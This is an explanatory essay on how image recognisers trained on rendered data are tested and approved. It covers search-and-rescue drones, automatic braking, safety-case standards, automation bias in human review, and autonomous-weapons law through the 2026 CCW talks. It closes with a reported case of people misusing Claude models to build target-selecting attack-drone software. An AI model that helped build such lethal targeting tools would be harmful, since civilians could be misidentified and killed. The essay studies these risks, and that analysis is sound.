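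Those who doubted the paint's effect had not tested it either. A Russian military channel quoted in Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) thought the stripes were unlikely to affect current algorithms. The outlet Defense Express, quoted in Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), pointed out that people still choose the targets and that an operator with a thermal camera may not even notice the paint. According to an expert comment published by RUSI, a British defence institute, the effect depends on the sensors, the algorithms and whether the paint also reduces the heat signature. Brave1, the Ukrainian defence innovation body, told RFE/RL that it was continuously adapting but declined to give specifics. Without detection rates for the same kind of truck with and without stripes, we cannot tell how well the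 paint works.

Whether a monitor can catch a failure depends largely on how the recogniser fails. If the recogniser draws a box around a repainted truck but mislabels it, a distance score may flag the unfamiliar features. If it draws no box, a monitor that scores boxes has nothing to flag, and only an audit of images in which the recogniser reported nothing can reveal the miss. Past field results can't establish whether a monitor will catch such failures, because an opponent, unlike fog, can keep changing the paint until something works.

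Training a recogniser to accept any paint can also lead it to label civilian vehicles as military. De Cubber warned that a system trained on military buses should not extend the label to school buses, and RFE/RL notes that civilian and military vehicles share the roads in question. When a vehicle looks unlike anything in the tested conditions, the system should therefore withhold a label instead of choosing the nearest one.

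## Deciding whether the system may be used, and within what limits

Test results can be used to decide whether the system may be used once someone has worked out what people or machines will do in response to each report, and when there is no report.

For a car that brakes by itself, even rare false detections can do more harm than good. Suppose a fleet drives a million hours a day, and in that time ten pedestrians step out in front of drivers who don't react. With 90% recall, the system prevents nine collisions. If it also brakes hard for no reason once every 1,000 hours, it makes 1,000 false stops a day. If one in a hundred of these injures someone in the car behind, ten people are injured. At one false stop per 10,000 hours, one person is injured. The injuries caused equal the collisions prevented at about one false stop per 1,100 hours. A regulator should require a much lower rate than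 that, because the people injured in the cars behind are not the ones the system protects.

For the mountain rescue service, a miss does most of its harm after the flight, when the rescuers use the empty result to decide where to search next. If *p* is the chance that the missing person is in a valley and *R* is the drone's recall, the chance that the person is there after a flight without a report is

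$$\frac{p(1-R)}{1-pR}$$

If *p* = 50% and recall is 96%, an empty result lowers the chance to 4%, and the team can reasonably search elsewhere. If recall is 55%, an empty result lowers the chance only to 31%.

### A drone that passes by day and fails in night rain

Suppose the service decided before the test that a condition passes if the 95% lower bound on recall is at least 90% and the drone makes no more than ten false reports an hour. Each trial is a separate flight past a volunteer.

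| Condition | Flights | Volunteer found | Recall | 95% lower bound | False reports per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 300 | 288 | 96% | 94% | 4 |
| Day, rain | 150 | 143 | 95% | 91% | 6 |
| Night, dry | 150 | 144 | 96% | 92% | 3 |
| Night, rain | 60 | 33 | 55% | 44% | 3 |

Over all 660 flights, recall is 92% with a lower bound just above 90%, so the drone would have been approved for use everywhere if judged on the average. It would also have passed separate tests in rain and in darkness.

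Refusing the drone altogether would prevent its use in three conditions where it works. More flights with the same version in night rain would waste time, because even the 95% upper bound on its recall there is about 66%, which is below the limit. A retest makes sense when the results are good but few. For example, if the drone had found 20 volunteers out of 20, the lower bound would be 86%, still below the limit even though it missed no one.

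The best choice here is to restrict how rescuers use the drone's results. The drone may fly in rain at night, and rescuers should follow up its reports, since few are false. But a flight that finds nothing does not count as a search, so the valley stays on the list until people cover it on foot or a later flight covers it in conditions where the system passed its tests.

A restriction also needs a trigger that the pilot can measure. "Night rain" could mean that the sun has set and any rain has fallen in the past hour, because coats and lenses stay wet after a shower. Drizzle at dusk counts as night rain until someone has tested it. The software should mark the valley "not searched" automatically, so that nobody has to remember the rule. To lift the restriction, the developer needs a new version that finds about 96% of volunteers on some 150 new flights.

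Restrictions only work if someone can recognise the bad condition before relying on the system. If the drone had missed people on some dry days and nobody could find out why, the service should have refused it. Cars are harder to restrict than drones because a shower can start at night during a motorway journey. The car then needs a safe response, such as slowing down and warning the driver early that automatic braking may not work.

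### What a safety case must say about renderings

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Only evidence of performance, such as "In real night rain, the drone found 33 of 60 volunteers", can support a claim about use. A statement such as "We trained on 200,000 rendered scenes of night rain" describes the developer's effort instead.

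For a recogniser trained on renderings, the safety case should give the number of rendered and real images for each label, the rendering method, and every other use of real images, including pre-training and choosing the threshold. It should list the measured differences between renderings and field images and describe how the developer checked for shortcuts. For each operating condition, it should either give a result on real images or list the condition as untested and excluded. It should report any simulated test together with its comparison with real results. It should name the changes that would make the safety case invalid, such as new camera firmware with a different gain control.

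Carmakers have the most developed rules for this. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but a function isn't good enough for the situation. Circumstances that set off such failures, typically ones like rain at night, are called "triggering conditions". Developers must identify hazards and triggering conditions, set acceptance criteria, test the scenarios they know to be hazardous, look for unknown ones, and keep monitoring after release. Restricting the function is a recognised remedy. The standard does not set an acceptable miss rate or a number of test kilometres, and developers must justify how far they rely on simulation.

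ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for machine learning in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It treats a dataset much like a safety-related component, with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance, and requires an argument that the AI system is safe enough. A developer would therefore have to specify what the renderings should contain and check that they do. But the document doesn't set a minimum share of real images or a maximum domain gap.

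The rescue service could more easily use AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021. It isn't limited to cars. It has six stages, from defining the model's role to deployment, and each stage produces part of the safety argument. Developers must set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data, and must not see the final verification data during development. A set rendered for the wrong thermal camera would fail on relevance, and one in which half the windows contain people might fail on balance. AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given, so the service would have to get its 90% figure from elsewhere. The York team also wrote it mainly for models that finish training before use, so a recogniser that adapts itself in flight needs further evidence.

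A developer could follow all three documents and still deliver a drone that misses nearly half the people in night rain, as long as they reported this in the safety case and excluded that condition, so someone has to read the exclusions.

### Why a human reviewer is not a sufficient remedy

Developers often respond to poor results by adding a person who checks the system's reports. This would not have helped with the drone's problem in night rain, where it missed 27 volunteers, because the reviewer sees only what the drone reports.

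Human review can remove false reports, but less reliably than the separate error rates of the recogniser and the reviewer suggest, because both work from the same image. Rain that hides a person's outline from the recogniser often hides it from the reviewer too. Suppose a recogniser mislabels 5% of images and a reviewer working alone mislabels 10%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.5% of images. If the reviewer is wrong on half of the images that the recogniser gets wrong, both are wrong on 2.5%.

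People also tend to accept a machine's answer, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong.

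A machine can also mislead people by failing to report an event. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task with instruments that were always correct. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the relevant events, while those with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce.

Rare targets are harder to spot even without automation. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer who watches the drone's whole video to catch the recogniser's misses is searching for something much rarer than one in a hundred.

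Time pressure makes matters worse, and an operator who receives 300 reports an hour has 12 seconds for each. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave volunteers either 9 or 4.5 seconds to screen each X-ray image of luggage. When an automated aid gave its advice first, the shorter time reduced performance as much as it did for people working alone. When the advice came after the volunteers' own inspection, they coped better with the shorter time than people working alone.

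None of these experiments involved drone operators looking at thermal images, so the size of the effects may differ. But they suggest that a reviewer should judge the image before seeing the label and should have information that the recogniser lacked, such as a closer pass, a second sensor or a phone call to the missing person. The tester should then measure the person and the recogniser together, under the real time limit and in each important condition, because otherwise the human check is an untested part of the system.

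### Weapons and the law

When the system is used in a weapon, a false report can kill someone, and the law sets conditions that recall and precision don't measure. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to refrain from attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), taking precautions means doing everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful and calling off the attack if it turns out not to be. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian.

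Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For a weapon with a recogniser, a reviewer needs field results for each condition of use. But Article 36 doesn't prescribe any tests, and states don't have to publish the outcome of the review or let an outsider check it. The United States is not a party to the treaty but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

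The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which covers the development, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The January 2023 version requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to be tested realistically, including against opponents who adapt. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official account, adds that commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

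The directive sets no maximum error rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy doesn't prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. A recogniser that only suggests targets to an operator usually counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior approval. For such systems, much depends on the human reviewer, who has the same limits as a reviewer in a rescue.

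The directive may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), who called the 2023 version the core policy, wrote to the defence secretary to ask about the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Anyone citing the directive should check which version is in force.

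According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current practice.

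### What an image of a person cannot establish

Even if a developer closed the domain gap completely, and a recogniser found every person in every field image without a false report, it could not determine whom anyone may lawfully attack. A farmer and a soldier in a work jacket can produce the same image, as the army's truck and the timber haulier's did in the earlier example. A visible rifle doesn't show that a person is a lawful target, because police officers, shepherds and military medics may carry one. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, which depends on what the person is doing and why.

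The law also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are incapacitated by wounds or sickness, provided they don't fight on or try to escape. In a thermal image, someone lying still behind a wall may be wounded, asleep or waiting to shoot. Soldiers may also signal surrender in ways the image doesn't show. Raised hands may be outside the frame, a white cloth may be invisible in LWIR, and a unit may have announced its surrender by radio.

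Renderings can hide this problem because the artist decides which figures are "combatants" and gives them a uniform, so the label is always correct and always visible. A network can then score 100% on renderings for a distinction that isn't visible in the real image.

A better recogniser can remove one cause of unlawful attacks, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank, but it can't show that an attack is lawful. That judgement needs information from outside the image and has to remain correct until the moment of the attack.

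### Prohibit, regulate or test

In a working paper for talks in September 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly and limiting all others to targets that are military by nature, which would exclude a civilian lorry or house that an army is using. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations warn of unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability.

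Other states hold that existing law is enough and that the weapons could reduce harm. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that such weapons had large advantages, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. (The statement is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript and not an official record.) The United States argued in a 2018 working paper that more accurate identification and guidance could reduce civilian casualties. In a later submission to the UN, it cited the Aegis and Phalanx ship defences as examples of weapons used for decades "without controversy".

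The argument that machines would do less harm is worth testing, because human soldiers also misidentify targets, especially when they are tired or afraid. But the record of Phalanx is weak evidence for it. Incoming missiles over the sea are fast and have few harmless lookalikes, while combatants and civilians in a village are harder to tell apart. Using Phalanx to predict performance in a village repeats the developer's mistake of testing in easy conditions. A fair comparison would give soldiers and machines the same scenes and the same time to judge them, and the published Maven figures don't show such a comparison.

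Recent demonstrations don't establish how reliable such systems are. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a Swedish test in January 2026 in which a drone ranked several objects and dropped an explosive on an armoured engineering vehicle. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by. One success in one trial is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* reports that many of the scientists and engineers at a military law symposium acknowledged that they did not yet know how precise such systems would be in the field.

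Only part of the disagreement is therefore about facts that better tests could supply. Someone who believes that a machine must never decide to kill a person will not change their mind because its error rate is low, while someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths might accept the machine if that number were low enough.

### The text of September 2026 and what followed

On 4 September 2026, an expert group of the parties to the CCW adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus after three years of work. The report contains elements for a possible instrument on these weapons but does not decide whether it would be binding. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) described the result as an agreement by the 128 parties on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use.

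As the group's chair presented it to the preparatory meeting the following week, the text characterises the weapons and affirms that humanitarian law applies to them. It calls for measures on responsibility and accountability, and for control and human judgement to ensure that the weapons are used lawfully. It also lists ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand its use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. It is hard to see how a state could meet that requirement for a recogniser it had tested only on renderings.

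The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On the last day of the talks, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded how the group understood the final wording. Under that understanding, the test is what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for. A particular formation that personnel have picked out themselves is a "specific group of targets". If personnel give the system a class of objects and it chooses among them, the system remains within the characterisation. A drone that attacks whatever its recogniser labels "truck" would therefore be covered.

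Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. It said that the text creates no new obligations, that each state conducts legal reviews according to its own obligations, and that human control need not be constant or direct. It also said that nothing in the text requires states to share training datasets. On that reading, the text would give an outside assessor no right to find out how much of a recogniser's training data was rendered.

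Others thought the text too weak. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had made late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Austria's statement supports the claim that states cut the text at the end, but not that those states were the United States and Russia.

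The group asked the treaty's review conference to endorse the elements and decide on further work. Before the conference met in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules, but their proposal failed. The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, and the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

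Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. That majority has limited weight in the CCW, where a single country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press explains in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. For at least two more years, then, there will be no specific international rule on how well a recogniser in a weapon must work, or on what evidence a state needs.

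### Builders outside any review

All these procedures assume that someone submits the system for review. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by the AI company Anthropic, describes a team that apparently did not. A small group in Russia, probably freelancers, used Anthropic's Claude models to develop software for attack drones that could select targets, including people, and act without human approval. The group had trained a recogniser on combat footage from Ukraine collected online, with "enemy" and "friendly" as labels. Anthropic banned the accounts.

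The footage was real, so this is not a case of harm from synthetic training data. But the labels "friendly" and "enemy" have the same defect as the rendered uniforms, because neither covers civilians. Anthropic describes simulations and work with real circuit boards, but no flights or measured error rate.

The account comes from the company whose product the group misused, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic could not verify the group's claims of Russian state funding. CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone*, a commentary by a doctoral researcher, notes that the report doesn't specify where the footage came from. Still, the account is credible evidence that a few people can start such a project without a safety case, a legal review or an independent test. Anthropic noticed the group because it used Anthropic's service, and the company could not have seen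 the same work done with freely available models on the group's own computers.
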